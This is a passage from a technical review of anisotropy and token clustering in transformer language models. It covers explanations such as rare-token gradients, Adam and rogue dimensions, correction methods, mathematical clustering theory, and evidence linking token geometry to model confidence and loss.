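The oldest explanation is that training pushes the unembedding vectors of rare tokens in a similar direction. After each prediction, plain gradient descent moves the correct token's unembedding vector towards the hidden state h, by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. It moves every other token's vector away from h, in proportion to that token's probability. A rare token is almost never the correct one, so nearly all of its updates point away from the hidden states. If the hidden states share a direction, the vectors of all rare tokens drift the opposite way.

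Gao and colleagues proposed this account in 2019 and called the result the representation degeneration problem. According to *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space* (2021), they attributed it mainly to the language-modelling objective and to weight tying, which uses one matrix for both the input embeddings and the unembedding. With tied weights, any drift in the unembedding vectors also shifts the input embeddings, so it is present at the start of the residual stream.

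Biś and colleagues showed in 2021 that the embeddings are spread almost evenly around a centre that has moved away from the origin, as in the example with the shared vector c, rather than in a narrow cone.

The rare-token account is incomplete, because the updates from one prediction cancel out. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the first is correct, their unembedding vectors change by +0.10, −0.09 and −0.01 times h. These changes sum to zero, so plain gradient descent would leave the average vector unchanged. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) attributes the shift to Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. Adam divides each update by a running estimate of that parameter's typical gradient size, which enlarges the small updates of rare tokens. In the first step, it makes all three updates the same size, with one towards h and two away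 from it, so the average moves away from h.

Adding the same vector to every unembedding vector doesn't change any probability, as Nielsen proved, so the prediction loss doesn't push their average back toward zero. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the shift starts in the output embeddings, not the input ones. This explains the alignment in the embedding tables well, but not why hidden states many layers later are also aligned.

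### A few dominant dimensions

Timkey and van Schijndel asked which coordinates produce the high cosines inside the network. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension:

cos(u, v) = sum over dimensions i of u(i) × v(i) / (|u| |v|)

They averaged each dimension's term over the random pairs, then divided that average by the average cosine to get the dimension's share. If all 768 dimensions contributed equally, each share would be 0.13%. The table gives the actual shares in the most anisotropic layer of each transformer.

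| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest dimension | Share from the largest three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 7.7% |

They called these "rogue dimensions". In XLNet's last layer, the largest one averages 180, while the other coordinates average about −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.77. One such coordinate is enough to make the vectors of unrelated tokens point in similar directions. If 767 coordinates vary randomly around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the vector they form has a length of about 27.7. Adding one coordinate that always equals 83, three times that length, raises the cosine between unrelated tokens to 0.9.

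With the five largest dimensions removed, the average cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model. Ethayarajh had found that in GPT-2's last layer, the vectors of the same word in different contexts were barely more similar than those of random words. Without the five dimensions, however, occurrences of the same word were clearly more similar than random pairs.

A coordinate with the same large value in every token would raise all cosines without changing which pairs are most similar. Rogue dimensions also vary a lot between tokens, so they do change which pairs are most similar. In GPT-2's last layer, cosines computed without the top three dimensions explained only 23% of the variance in the original cosines. In layer 11 of BERT, cosines computed without just one dimension explained only 5%.

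Yet the models hardly use some of these dimensions for prediction. Timkey and van Schijndel set single dimensions to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In the last layer of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominate the cosine had almost no effect. The mismatch between a dimension's effect on the cosine and its effect on predictions was milder in BERT. The rogue dimensions often track the full stop or the first position in the text.

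### Massive activations and attention sinks

In larger language models, a few coordinates of the first token, or of other tokens with little meaning, take extremely large values, called massive activations. The same tokens often act as attention sinks, meaning that many attention heads give them a large share of the attention weight whatever the text is about.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traced the trigger to one coordinate in the input of a single feed-forward network. Once that coordinate passes a threshold, the network's output contains the massive activations.

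Normalisation turns a token with a massive activation into a nearly constant vector. Suppose a token has one coordinate of 1,000 and 4,095 others with a standard deviation of 1. After normalisation to length 64, the large coordinate is 63.9 and the others have a standard deviation of 0.06, so almost nothing of the token's own content remains. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) argues that models use these near-constant vectors to create attention sinks. But sinks don't strictly require massive activations, because changing the normalisation can suppress the activations while the sinks persist.

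Massive activations on first tokens can't explain most of the average cosine, because in passages of 128 tokens only about one random pair in 16,000 consists of two first tokens. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, Timkey and van Schijndel found a mean cosine above 0.99 between first tokens, but the mean between tokens at other positions was 0.62.

### Self-attention and models without text tokens

Rare tokens don't seem to be the only cause of anisotropy. Models that read and predict single characters or bytes have few rare items in their vocabularies, yet Godey and colleagues found that three of them, ByT5, CANINE-c and MANTa-LM, had even higher average cosines than comparable models that predict words or parts of words. Anisotropy isn't limited to text models either. In three families of speech models, every layer had an average cosine of at least 0.2. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural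 Representations of Speech* (2025) reports 0.46 for one of them, wav2vec2, with similar values for pairs from the same recording and pairs from different ones.

Several image transformers were anisotropic, but ViT had low average cosine similarity between token vectors and MiT was close to isotropic. Most convolutional networks, which don't rely on attention, were isotropic.

Godey and colleagues suspect that attention itself tends to make token vectors point in a similar direction. They added the same vector to all the inputs of an untrained transformer block. The cosines between outputs were slightly higher than those between inputs, whatever the length of the added vector. Longer vectors also made the attention weights more concentrated on a few tokens. In BERT models saved at different stages of training, the average query and the average key moved along a common line while attention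 became more concentrated.

The evidence from trained models is only correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. The dot product of the average query with the average key can't sharpen attention, because it is the same at every position and the softmax cancels it. Any sharpening has to come from how individual keys vary along the direction the queries share.

Attention isn't necessary for anisotropy either, since ELMo's token vectors are anisotropic and its recurrent layers have no attention. *Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026) studied Mamba-130M, another recurrent model without attention, and measured an average cosine of 0.9999 between its internal states for unrelated sentences. The study is small, and some of its figures are hard to reconcile. For averaged token outputs from the same model, it reports 0.997 on one set of sentences and 0.45 on another.

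Most of these explanations are compatible because they concern different parts of the model. Rare tokens and Adam explain the shift in the embedding tables. Rogue dimensions show where the shared component lies in the hidden states but don't explain why it arose. Massive activations explain the extreme vectors of a few tokens, and attention may add to the alignment within the layers. Separately, attention can make the tokens of one text more alike in deeper layers. The byte-level models show that rare subword tokens aren't the only cause, and the large Pythia models show that a transformer doesn't have to be anisotropic.

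### Ways to correct for it

The simplest correction is centring, which subtracts a layer's mean token vector, computed over a broad sample of texts, from each token vector in that layer. This removes a constant offset but does not change the variance of the rogue dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel tested corrections by comparing the resulting cosines with human ratings of word similarity in four datasets. Centring helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three dimensions still determined which pairs looked similar.

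Centring also removes whatever the sampled tokens have in common. If the sample is a single prompt, this includes the topic and could include a direction that marks the whole prompt as easy to predict. Centring a prompt's vectors on their own mean also makes them sum to zero. If the centred vectors have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine is then exactly −1/(n − 1) for n tokens, or about −0.01 for 100 tokens, whatever the prompt. Using a mean from a wider sample avoids this.

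Massive activations can distort the mean. Suppose the first of 128 tokens has a value of 1,000 in one coordinate and the others have 0 there. The mean in that coordinate is 7.8, so centring gives the other tokens a value of −7.8. If the rest of each token's vector has length 10, unrelated tokens now have a cosine of 0.38 instead of 0. It is safer to leave the first token and other sinks out of the mean.

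In 2018, Mu and Viswanath proposed a stronger correction called "all-but-the-top", which also removes the directions of greatest variance. After centring, we compute the principal components (perpendicular directions ordered by how much the vectors vary along them) and delete the first few from every vector. They suggested deleting d/100 components from d-dimensional vectors, or about 7 in GPT-2. This can remove rogue dimensions even when they don't line up with single coordinates.

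The result depends on how many components we delete. In RoBERTa's last layer, deleting one worked better than deleting seven, while in GPT-2's last layer no number helped much. Deleting the top components could also remove part of the confidence signal we want to study. In word embeddings, these components tend to encode word frequency, and a model's confidence may depend on frequency, since the token frequency neurons that Stolfo and colleagues described change the entropy of its output.

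Standardising subtracts the mean and then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that every coordinate varies equally. It was the most successful correction in the word-similarity tests, with gains everywhere except in BERT's early layers. After standardising, the last layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones, which suggests that they still held information about word meaning that rogue dimensions had obscured. But like whitening, standardising magnifies coordinates that barely vary. A coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.01 grows by a factor of 1,000 relative to one with a standard deviation of 10, even if its variation is noise.

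Rank-based similarity replaces each coordinate by its rank within the vector and computes the correlation between the two lists of ranks, so it needs no sample of other texts. For example, the vectors (180, 0.3, −0.5, 1.1) and (180, −0.6, 0.9, −0.2) have a cosine above 0.999, but their ranks, (4, 2, 1, 3) and (4, 1, 3, 2), have a correlation of 0.4. The value 180 now counts only as the top rank, and among 768 coordinates it would hardly affect the correlation. Using ranks improved the match with human ratings in every layer, though often less than standardising did. Ranks discard the sizes of all coordinates, including differences that affect the logits.

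We can also leave the vectors unchanged and compare each cosine with a random-pair baseline, as Ethayarajh did. We compute the average cosine μ between unrelated tokens at the same layer and subtract it from the cosine of interest. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* also divides the difference by 1 − μ. In the earlier example, μ is 0.9, and two tokens whose individual parts have a cosine of 0.5 have a raw cosine of 0.95. The corrected value is (0.95 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0.5, which matches the cosine of the individual parts.

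Subtracting a layer's baseline cosine from every cosine in that layer makes layers and models easier to compare without removing anything from the vectors. But it can't change the order of the pairs, so if one rogue dimension determines which pairs have the highest cosines, it still does after the subtraction.

Averages over several tokens need extra care because averaging makes the shared component c larger relative to the individual parts. The individual parts partly cancel, so the average of n of them has a length of about 1/√n, while c keeps its length of 3. The cosine between unrelated texts is then 0.9 for single tokens, 0.989 for averages of ten and 0.999 for averages of 100. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) shows that this effect can dominate comparisons between languages. The effect would also make long answers look more alike than short ones, even if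 the model was no more certain of them.

### Whether anisotropy harms a model

*Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (Cai et al., 2021) argues that token vectors form separate clusters and are isotropic, or evenly spread across directions, within them. It therefore disputes that a model whose vectors lie in a narrow cone wastes most of its space. Suppose the tokens are split equally between two clusters whose centres lie 3 units from the overall mean, on opposite sides, and each token is offset from its centre by 1 unit in a random direction. Measured from the overall mean, the cosine is about 0.9 within a cluster and −0.9 between clusters, so the average is near 0 even though the vectors are far from evenly spread. Subtracting each cluster's own mean would leave only the evenly spread offsets.

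Rajaee and Pilehvar tested a similar idea in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy* (2021). After they grouped the vectors and centred each group separately, the vectors from BERT and RoBERTa were almost isotropic. Those from GPT-2 were not, which contradicts the result of Cai and colleagues. Rajaee and Pilehvar suggest that the results may differ because Cai and colleagues used a different measure, based on cosines.

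If anisotropy were harmful, reducing it should improve performance. In *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers*, Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2021) tried three methods of reducing it while fine-tuning pretrained models on language understanding, translation and summarisation, and none gave consistent gains. One method, spectrum control, evens out the singular values of the output matrix. It raised one isotropy measure from 0.88 to its maximum of 1.00 in a translation model, but the model's English–Romanian score on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, fell from 26.2 to 22.9.

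These results are good evidence against isotropy calibration as a routine step in fine-tuning, but weaker evidence about anisotropy itself. Cosine regularisation, another of the three methods, barely changed the isotropy measures in translation and summarisation, so its null results there don't test whether anisotropy is harmful. Spectrum control did change them, and on some tasks the models ended up predicting the same class every time, but forcing a pretrained matrix into a new shape could cause such damage for reasons unrelated to isotropy.

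Changing training from the start might work better. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* reports better embeddings and, with enough training data, better performance on other tasks. However, *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites work showing that full isotropy can conflict with clustering and linear classification, and suggests that anisotropy may help models generalise by reducing the number of dimensions they use. The average cosine is therefore a poor indicator of a model's quality.

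### What this means for confidence

A component shared by all the final hidden states adds the same amount to a given token's logit in every context, whether or not the model is certain. For example, if two tokens have the unembedding vectors (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and every hidden state has 9 as its first coordinate, that coordinate adds 0 to both logits.

| Hidden states in two contexts | Cosine between them | Probabilities in the first context | Probabilities in the second context |
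|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 3, 0) and (9, 0, 3) | 0.90 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.95 |
| (9, 3, 3) and (9, 0, 0) | 0.90 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |

Both pairs have the same cosine, but in the first the model confidently predicts a different token in each context, while in the second it has low confidence in both.

GPT-2's last layer is close to this example. Three dimensions account for 97% of its average cosine, and removing such dimensions hardly changes its predictions. Two random hidden states in that layer have a cosine of about 0.9, so a value that high is not by itself evidence that the model is certain. A difference in cosine between confident and unsure predictions could still be informative if both groups come from the same model and layer and the difference doesn't depend on a few rogue dimensions or on first tokens.

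## How attention draws token vectors together over the layers

Attention adds a weighted average, computed from the vectors in the context, to each token's vector, so it can make the token vectors in a text more alike with every layer. In *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023) found that the vectors form clusters if this averaging continues indefinitely. They suggested that these clusters indicate how many next tokens are likely.

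### Tokens as points on a sphere

Their model treats the n tokens of a prompt as n points on a sphere of radius 1, on the grounds that normalisation fixes the length of each vector. A continuous time t replaces the layer number, so one layer corresponds to a short step in time. At every moment, token i gives token j this weight:

weight(i, j) = exp(β × cos(x_i, x_j)) / sum over all tokens k of exp(β × cos(x_i, x_k))

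Token i then moves along the sphere towards the weighted average of all tokens, including itself. The inverse temperature β controls how sharply attention concentrates. At β = 0 all tokens get equal weight, and at high β nearly all the weight goes to the token itself and its closest neighbours.

A real attention head uses learned query and key matrices to compute the attention weights, and a value matrix to transform the vectors it averages. In the simplified model, all three are the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. The model also has only one head and no feed-forward layers, and tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

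Under these assumptions, the tokens converge to a single point from almost every starting arrangement, for any β, provided the sphere has at least three dimensions. The exceptions include two tokens at exactly opposite points, which never move. Geshkovski and colleagues credit this general result to work from 2017 and 2024. They themselves proved that the distance to the final point shrinks exponentially if there are at least as many dimensions as tokens and the starting points are random.

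The query and key matrices matter less to this result than the value matrix. If the value matrix is the identity and all tokens start in the same half of the sphere, they converge to one point whatever the query and key matrices are. Real token vectors often lie in a narrow cone, which would satisfy that starting condition. But if the value matrix is minus the identity, tokens move away from the weighted average and spread out. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) showed that in a version of the model without normalisation, the shape the tokens approach depends on the value matrix's eigenvalues.

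### The case of two tokens

With two tokens, we can follow the whole process through their cosine γ. Each token gives the other the weight

w = exp(βγ) / (exp(β) + exp(βγ))

and gives itself the rest, which doesn't move it. The part of x₂ that is perpendicular to x₁ is x₂ − γx₁, so the first token moves at the velocity w(x₂ − γx₁). This raises the cosine at the rate w(1 − γ²). The second token contributes the same amount, which gives

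dγ/dt = 2w(1 − γ²)

| β | Cosine γ | Weight w on the other token | Rate at which γ grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.00012 | 0.00025 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

Two tokens at right angles take about 1.9 units of time to reach a cosine of 0.9 at β = 1, and about 460 at β = 9. But two tokens that already have a cosine of 0.9 approach each other fairly quickly at β = 9, more than 400 times as fast as two tokens at right angles.

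Two tight clusters of equal size follow the same equation, because the number of tokens in each cluster cancels out of the weights. At high β, tokens that start close together therefore merge early, and the resulting clusters then hardly move for a long time. This state is called metastable because it looks stable but eventually ends.

### How long clusters last

Geshkovski and colleagues saw metastable states in simulations on a circle. The tokens gathered into two clusters at β = 4 and three at β = 9, and stayed in them for a while. They left open whether this happens in general.

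Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, proved that tokens can remain near several clusters for an exponentially long time before they collapse to one. They tracked the interaction energy, which is large when tokens point the same way:

E = 1/(2βn²) × sum over all i and j of exp(β × cos(x_i, x_j))

For two tokens at β = 1, the energy is 0.93 when they are at right angles and 1.36 when they coincide. In the simplified model, the energy never decreases. When time is suitably rescaled, it rises in steps, staying flat while the clusters hold and jumping when some of them merge.

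In *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models*, Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2024) studied the limit of very many tokens that start spread almost evenly over the sphere. The tokens stay close to a metastable pattern with a regular structure, such as a periodic one, and β determines which pattern.

Tokens can also converge without first splitting into several clusters. When the number of tokens is fixed and the dimension is high enough, random starting points are almost at right angles to each other. Geshkovski and colleagues proved that all the pairwise cosines then rise along nearly the same curve, so the tokens converge together. Their simulations with 32 tokens in 128 dimensions and random query, key and value matrices still showed metastable regions, so the high-dimensional result doesn't rule out clusters in practice.

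Language models such as GPT-2 use causal attention, so each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) proved that tokens still collapse to one point when the value matrix is the identity. The first token attends only to itself and never moves, so the others converge to its position. The paper notes that simulations rarely reach this state, because the tokens stay in several clusters for a very long time. It compares the clusters to cars that arrive one by one and park wherever there is room. It also predicts that the final arrangement depends mainly on the value matrix's eigenvalue with the largest real part and the corresponding eigenspace.

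Real models also have different weights in each layer, so the point that attracts the tokens can move. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) represents this with a ball on a hill whose summit moves, and shows that varying attention across layers can by itself produce metastable structures.

Context length also matters. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) identified a phase transition, an abrupt change in behaviour, for attention over long contexts. Length may have an effect because a token gives itself a smaller share of its attention in a longer context. If all tokens are at right angles and β = 9, that share is 99.99% in a context of two tokens but only 7.5% in a context of 100,000. A value of β that keeps tokens apart in a short text may therefore be too low for a long one.

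### Rank collapse

The simplified model changes each token's position gradually, as a residual connection does when it adds a layer's output to the existing vector. Without residual connections, each layer would replace the vectors with averages, and the tokens would converge much faster. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas proved in 2021 that in a network of attention layers without residual connections or feed-forward layers, all tokens approach the same vector at a rate doubly exponential in the number of layers. Researchers call this rank collapse, because a matrix with one row per token has rank 1 when all its rows are equal.

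An example with two vectors of length 1 at right angles shows how much a residual connection helps. At β = 1, each token's average is 0.73 times its own vector plus 0.27 times the other.

| What the layer outputs | Cosine after one layer |
|---|---|
| The average alone | 0.65 |
| The original vector plus the average | 0.30 |
| The original vector, at ten times the length, plus the average | 0.05 |

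The last row resembles models such as GPT-2, where attention takes as input a normalised copy of the residual stream, whose own vectors may be much longer. BERT instead normalises the sum after each block, so the vectors can't keep growing. Rigollet's analysis confirms that token vectors contract at different speeds under the common ways of normalising.

Feed-forward layers can enlarge a small difference between two token vectors, but they can't separate equal vectors, because equal inputs give equal outputs. Once rank collapse is complete and all the token vectors in a text are equal, every weighted average of them is also the same, so no later layer can reverse the collapse.

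There is less theory for networks with all of these components. Geshkovski and colleagues leave feed-forward layers and multiple heads to future work. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* cites a 2024 study that included feed-forward layers and accurately predicted the final arrangement of the tokens.

### An informal test on trained models

In 2026 a post on the forum LessWrong, *Part 1* of a series about this theory, looked for the predicted clusters in seven trained models: GPT-2 in four sizes, BERT-base, ALBERT-base and ALBERT-xlarge. ALBERT is a relative of BERT that applies the same layer repeatedly, so it can run for more iterations than it was trained for. The eight test texts ranged from about 23 to 512 tokens and included English and French prose, Python code and LaTeX.

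The main measure is the share of token pairs in a text whose cosine is above 0.9.

| Model | Share of pairs above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| ALBERT-base, 12 iterations, as in training | about 0 |
| ALBERT-base, many more iterations | about 1.0 |
| ALBERT-xlarge, up to 48 iterations | below about 0.30 |
| GPT-2 Small, highest values | 0.87 to 0.97 |
| GPT-2 Large and XL | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| ALBERT-base with random weights | 1.0 by about layer 3 |
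| GPT-2 Large with random weights | about 0.75 |

ALBERT-base's token vectors thus collapse almost completely, but only well beyond the depth the model was trained for. The post calls clustering universal, which overstates the results for GPT-2 Large and XL by this measure. GPT-2 Small's high share is hard to interpret because the post doesn't centre the vectors, and random tokens from different texts already have an average cosine of nearly 0.9 in that model's last layer.

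According to the post's revised text, token vectors collapse faster in untrained models with random weights than in trained ones, so clustering comes from the architecture and training slows it down. This reverses the claim in an older draft, parts of which remain in the post, that the untrained control doesn't cluster and that models therefore learn to cluster.

A follow-up post, *transformers resist their own architecture*, keeps the revised claim and examines GPT-2 Large more closely. With random weights, most token pairs had a cosine above 0.9 by layer 5. With trained weights, the tokens stayed further apart, and nearly all the pairs above 0.9 belonged to the same cluster. The post suggests that random GPT-2 Large doesn't collapse completely because each layer pulls the tokens towards a different point, whereas ALBERT's repeated layer always pulls them towards the same one. This fits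 the theory, but the comparison covers only two architectures.

The evidence for metastability, in which clusters form quickly and merge slowly, is weaker in trained models than the evidence for clustering. The clustering algorithm in these posts counts as few as two tokens as a cluster, and it finds around 50 clusters in every trained model. *Part 1* first tested for metastability by dividing how long the cluster phase lasted on a real text by how long the token vectors took to collapse on a string of repeated full stops. It reported metastability as "confirmed" for the 12-layer BERT but found "no separation" for the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium. The post now rejects this ratio because the two durations come from different inputs, but it gives no results for the replacement.

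Contrary to the prediction, the energy did not rise steadily in any trained model. For each text and each of four values of β, it fell in at least one layer, although it ended higher than it started. In the models with random weights, it generally rose throughout. The post treats the results at high β and the severity of the drops as provisional.

Something in trained models must therefore push tokens apart. The post suggests value matrices with negative eigenvalues as the cause, which is plausible because a value matrix of minus the identity makes the energy fall. Feed-forward layers could also push tokens apart, and the measurements can't separate the two causes because they compare the vectors before and after a whole layer. The theorem assumes identity matrices and no feed-forward layers, so the result shows only that these assumptions matter, although the post describes it as a falsification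 of the theory.

Another of the post's supposed falsifications rests on a misreading of the theorem it cites, which is that tokens converge whenever there are at least three dimensions. The theorem doesn't cover the speed of convergence. The post takes it to mean that more dimensions make convergence faster, and treats it as contradicted because ALBERT-xlarge, with 2,048 dimensions, collapses more slowly than ALBERT-base, with 768.

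The post proposes instead that the value matrix's largest absolute eigenvalue determines how fast a model collapses. For ALBERT-xlarge, this eigenvalue is 1.278, and the post estimates that the model would take about 75 iterations to collapse. But the formula it gives, log(0.9)/log(1.278), equals −0.43, so the estimate doesn't support the proposal. The post also acknowledges that the eigenvalues leave out the output matrix that follows the value matrix.

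The post also wrongly says that all its models use RMSNorm. GPT-2 and BERT use LayerNorm, so dividing each vector by its length, as the post does, doesn't reproduce the vectors the next block receives. This probably has little effect on the contrast between trained and random weights, but it could change the exact shares.

### Do clusters mean a confident prediction?

Geshkovski and colleagues propose a direct link between clustering and confidence. They treat the final set of token vectors as an encoding of the next-token distribution, and write that its clustering "indicates a small number of possible outcomes". Under this interpretation, a collapse to one point would remove all randomness from the next token, which conflicts with how language models behave. They resolve this by noting that the tokens can stay in several clusters for a long time.

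The theorems describe only where the token vectors lie. The simplified model has no vocabulary, unembedding matrix or output softmax, so it can't assign a probability to a word. In a model like GPT-2, the distribution for the next token depends only on the final hidden state at the last position in the text. The final states at earlier positions give the predictions for earlier tokens.

For example, suppose a vocabulary has two tokens with the unembedding vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a prompt has four positions.

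| Final hidden states at the four positions | Cosines between positions | Next-token probabilities at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5), (5, 5), (5, 5), (5, 5) | all 1 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| (7, 0), (7, 0), (7, 0), (7, 0) | all 1 | 0.999, 0.001 |
| (0, 7), (7, 0), (0, 7), (7, 0) | 0 or 1 | 0.999, 0.001 |

The first two clouds are equally tight, but the first gives the least confident prediction possible and the second gives a nearly certain one. The third cloud has two clusters, yet its prediction is as confident as the second's.

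If the token vectors collapse completely, all the final states are equal and the model gives the same distribution at every position, whether sharp or flat. Average surprisal over the text is lowest when this distribution matches how often each token occurs there. A collapsed model that put nearly all its probability on one token would be confident at every position but wrong at almost all of them in ordinary text.

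The LessWrong posts don't test the link between the models' internal geometry and their predictions. *Part 1* covers only the geometry and measures no predictions. The follow-up asserts that a collapsed ALBERT-base would output only "a repeated token or two", but its discussion of the collapse includes neither the outputs nor their probabilities. The blog post *yet another training metric* (2025) expresses doubt that the interaction energy has a preferred direction. It argues that a high or low value only reflects what the model is predicting, and that the theory's assumptions remove much of what makes transformers work.

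A weaker link is more plausible. The number of clusters might indicate how many different kinds of prediction a model makes across a text, because positions with similar final states tend to have similar predictions. This differs from the number of likely tokens at one position. A model could have 50 clusters if it is certain of a different word at each of 50 positions, but only one cluster if it is equally unsure at all of them.

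## Spread of the tokens within one prompt and the model's loss

If tight clusters of tokens accompany good predictions, they should be more common in texts that a trained model predicts well. An early comparison covered only the few tokens in the answer to a question. Later work measured the spread of all the tokens in long prompts and compared it with the model's loss, the average surprisal over the text.

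### Answer tokens in a question-answering model

*Unsupervised Evaluation for Question Answering with Transformers* (Muttenthaler, Augenstein and Bjerva, 2020) studied DistilBERT, a six-layer version of BERT. The model reads a question and a passage and marks where the answer starts and ends. It was fine-tuned on either SQuAD, which has factual questions about Wikipedia articles, or SubjQA, which has questions about opinions in customer reviews.

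For each true answer of more than one token, they averaged the cosines between the hidden states of its tokens, after reducing these vectors to the principal components that explain 95% of the variance. This reduction normally subtracts the mean, so the cosines were probably computed on centred vectors. The table shows how much higher the average cosine was when the model found the right answer than when it didn't.

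| Layer | SQuAD test set | SubjQA test set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.031 | −0.034 |
| 2 | +0.021 | −0.031 |
| 3 | +0.028 | −0.020 |
| 4 | +0.023 | +0.109 |
| 5 | +0.094 | +0.133 |
| 6 | +0.095 | +0.129 |

The differences in layers 5 and 6 were statistically significant in both datasets, but the two groups overlapped. *Subjective Question Answering* (Muttenthaler, 2020), a master's thesis on the same finding, reports that the average cosine at layer 5 on SubjQA exceeded 0.5 for about 64% of right answers and 29% of wrong ones.

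Muttenthaler and colleagues then trained a small network to predict from these cosines whether an answer was right. They scored it by macro F1, which gives equal weight to how well it identifies right and wrong answers. On SubjQA, the cosines scored 69.4%, compared with 61.9% for simple cues such as the answer's length and its word overlap with the question. On SQuAD, the cosines scored only 49.2%, barely better than always guessing the more common outcome (45.7%), while the simple cues scored 87.2%. Adding cosine features to the cues raised the best scores to 76.4% on SubjQA and 88.4% on SQuAD.

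The cosines are measured on the tokens of the true answer, which nobody knows when the model answers a new question. Fine-tuning also trains the model to tell answer tokens apart from the rest of the passage, so the tokens of an answer it has found may cluster for that reason. A model that predicts the next token isn't trained to make this distinction.

### Cosines across a whole prompt

*The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) is the study of intrinsic dimension mentioned in the first section. Its first version, from January 2025, measured the average cosine among all the tokens of a prompt. It used 2,244 texts from the Pile, a collection drawn from 22 sources, each cut to its first 1,024 tokens so that length couldn't affect the results.

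The experiment compares each text with shuffled versions of itself, made by cutting the text into 4^S blocks of equal size and putting the blocks in random order. At S = 0 the text stays intact, at S = 1 four blocks of 256 tokens are shuffled, and at S = 5 every token is shuffled individually. The tokens are the same at every level, but higher levels preserve less of the text's grammar and meaning.

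In Llama 3 8B, the average cosine between token representations rose with the degree of shuffling and towards the later layers. It was closer to 0 in ordinary text. Shuffled text is much harder to predict, so the tokens were more aligned when the model predicted worse, which is the opposite of what one would expect if alignment were a sign of confidence.

However, real text and random strings of tokens differ in many ways besides predictability. The first version doesn't report whether ordinary prompts with higher cosines have higher losses, and the later version leaves cosine out, so the evidence on cosine is limited to the effect of shuffling.

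### Estimating intrinsic dimension from neighbours

The intrinsic dimension of a cloud of points is the number of directions in which it spreads locally. A bent wire has intrinsic dimension 1, although each point on it has three coordinates. Viswanathan and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of the cloud formed by a prompt's token representations from the distances between each token and its nearest neighbours.

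If the points around a token are evenly spread in d dimensions, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball that reaches the second-nearest. A ball with half the radius has 1/2^d of the volume, so the probability that the nearest neighbour is less than half as far away as the second is 1/2 in one dimension, 1/4 in two and about 1/1,000 in ten. When d is large, the two neighbours are usually at almost the same distance.

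Let μ be the distance to the second neighbour divided by the distance to the first. By the same argument, the probability that μ exceeds a value m is m^(−d), and the average of ln(μ) is 1/d. An estimator called TwoNN turns this around:

d = (N − 1) / sum over all N tokens of ln(μ_i)

If the average logarithm is 1, the second neighbour is typically 2.7 times as far away as the first, and the estimate is about 1. If the average is 0.1, the second neighbour is only about 11% further, and the estimate is about 10. Estimates for single prompts are on the order of 10, even though each vector has 4,096 coordinates.

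The first version of the study mostly used the first two neighbours. The later version used a generalisation called GRIDE, mainly with the second and fourth neighbours, and checked the results with two other estimators. The values depend on the estimator and the number of neighbours.

The estimates also depend on the assumption that tokens are evenly spread around each point. In a check on six prompts in Llama, the density stayed roughly constant out to about 20 neighbours. Viswanathan and colleagues also measured the angle at each token between the directions to its two nearest neighbours. If neighbours were evenly spread, these directions would be independent and the angle would average 90 degrees. An average of 60 degrees would suggest that tokens are all about equally far from one another, like points with unrelated offsets from a common centre. At layer 10 of Llama, the average was closer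 to 60 degrees in shuffled prompts than in ordinary ones, so it's safer to use the estimates to compare prompts than to read them as exact counts.

### How shuffling can raise both cosine and dimension

In all the models, intrinsic dimension peaks in the early to middle layers, and shuffling raises the peak. When Viswanathan and colleagues replaced random words in Wikipedia text with unrelated ones, the average dimension in Llama also rose. It was already higher with 10% of the words replaced and mostly levelled off at 40% to 60%.

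Tokens can point in more similar directions and also fill more dimensions, because cosine similarity depends on where the tokens lie relative to the origin, while intrinsic dimension depends only on the distances between them. An invented example with four tokens shows the difference.

| | Token vectors | Average cosine | Shape of the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | (1, −3, 0), (1, −1, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 3, 0) | 0.02 | a line, dimension 1 |
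| Shuffled text | (10, 2, 2), (10, 2, −2), (10, −2, 2), (10, −2, −2) | 0.90 | a flat square, dimension 2 |

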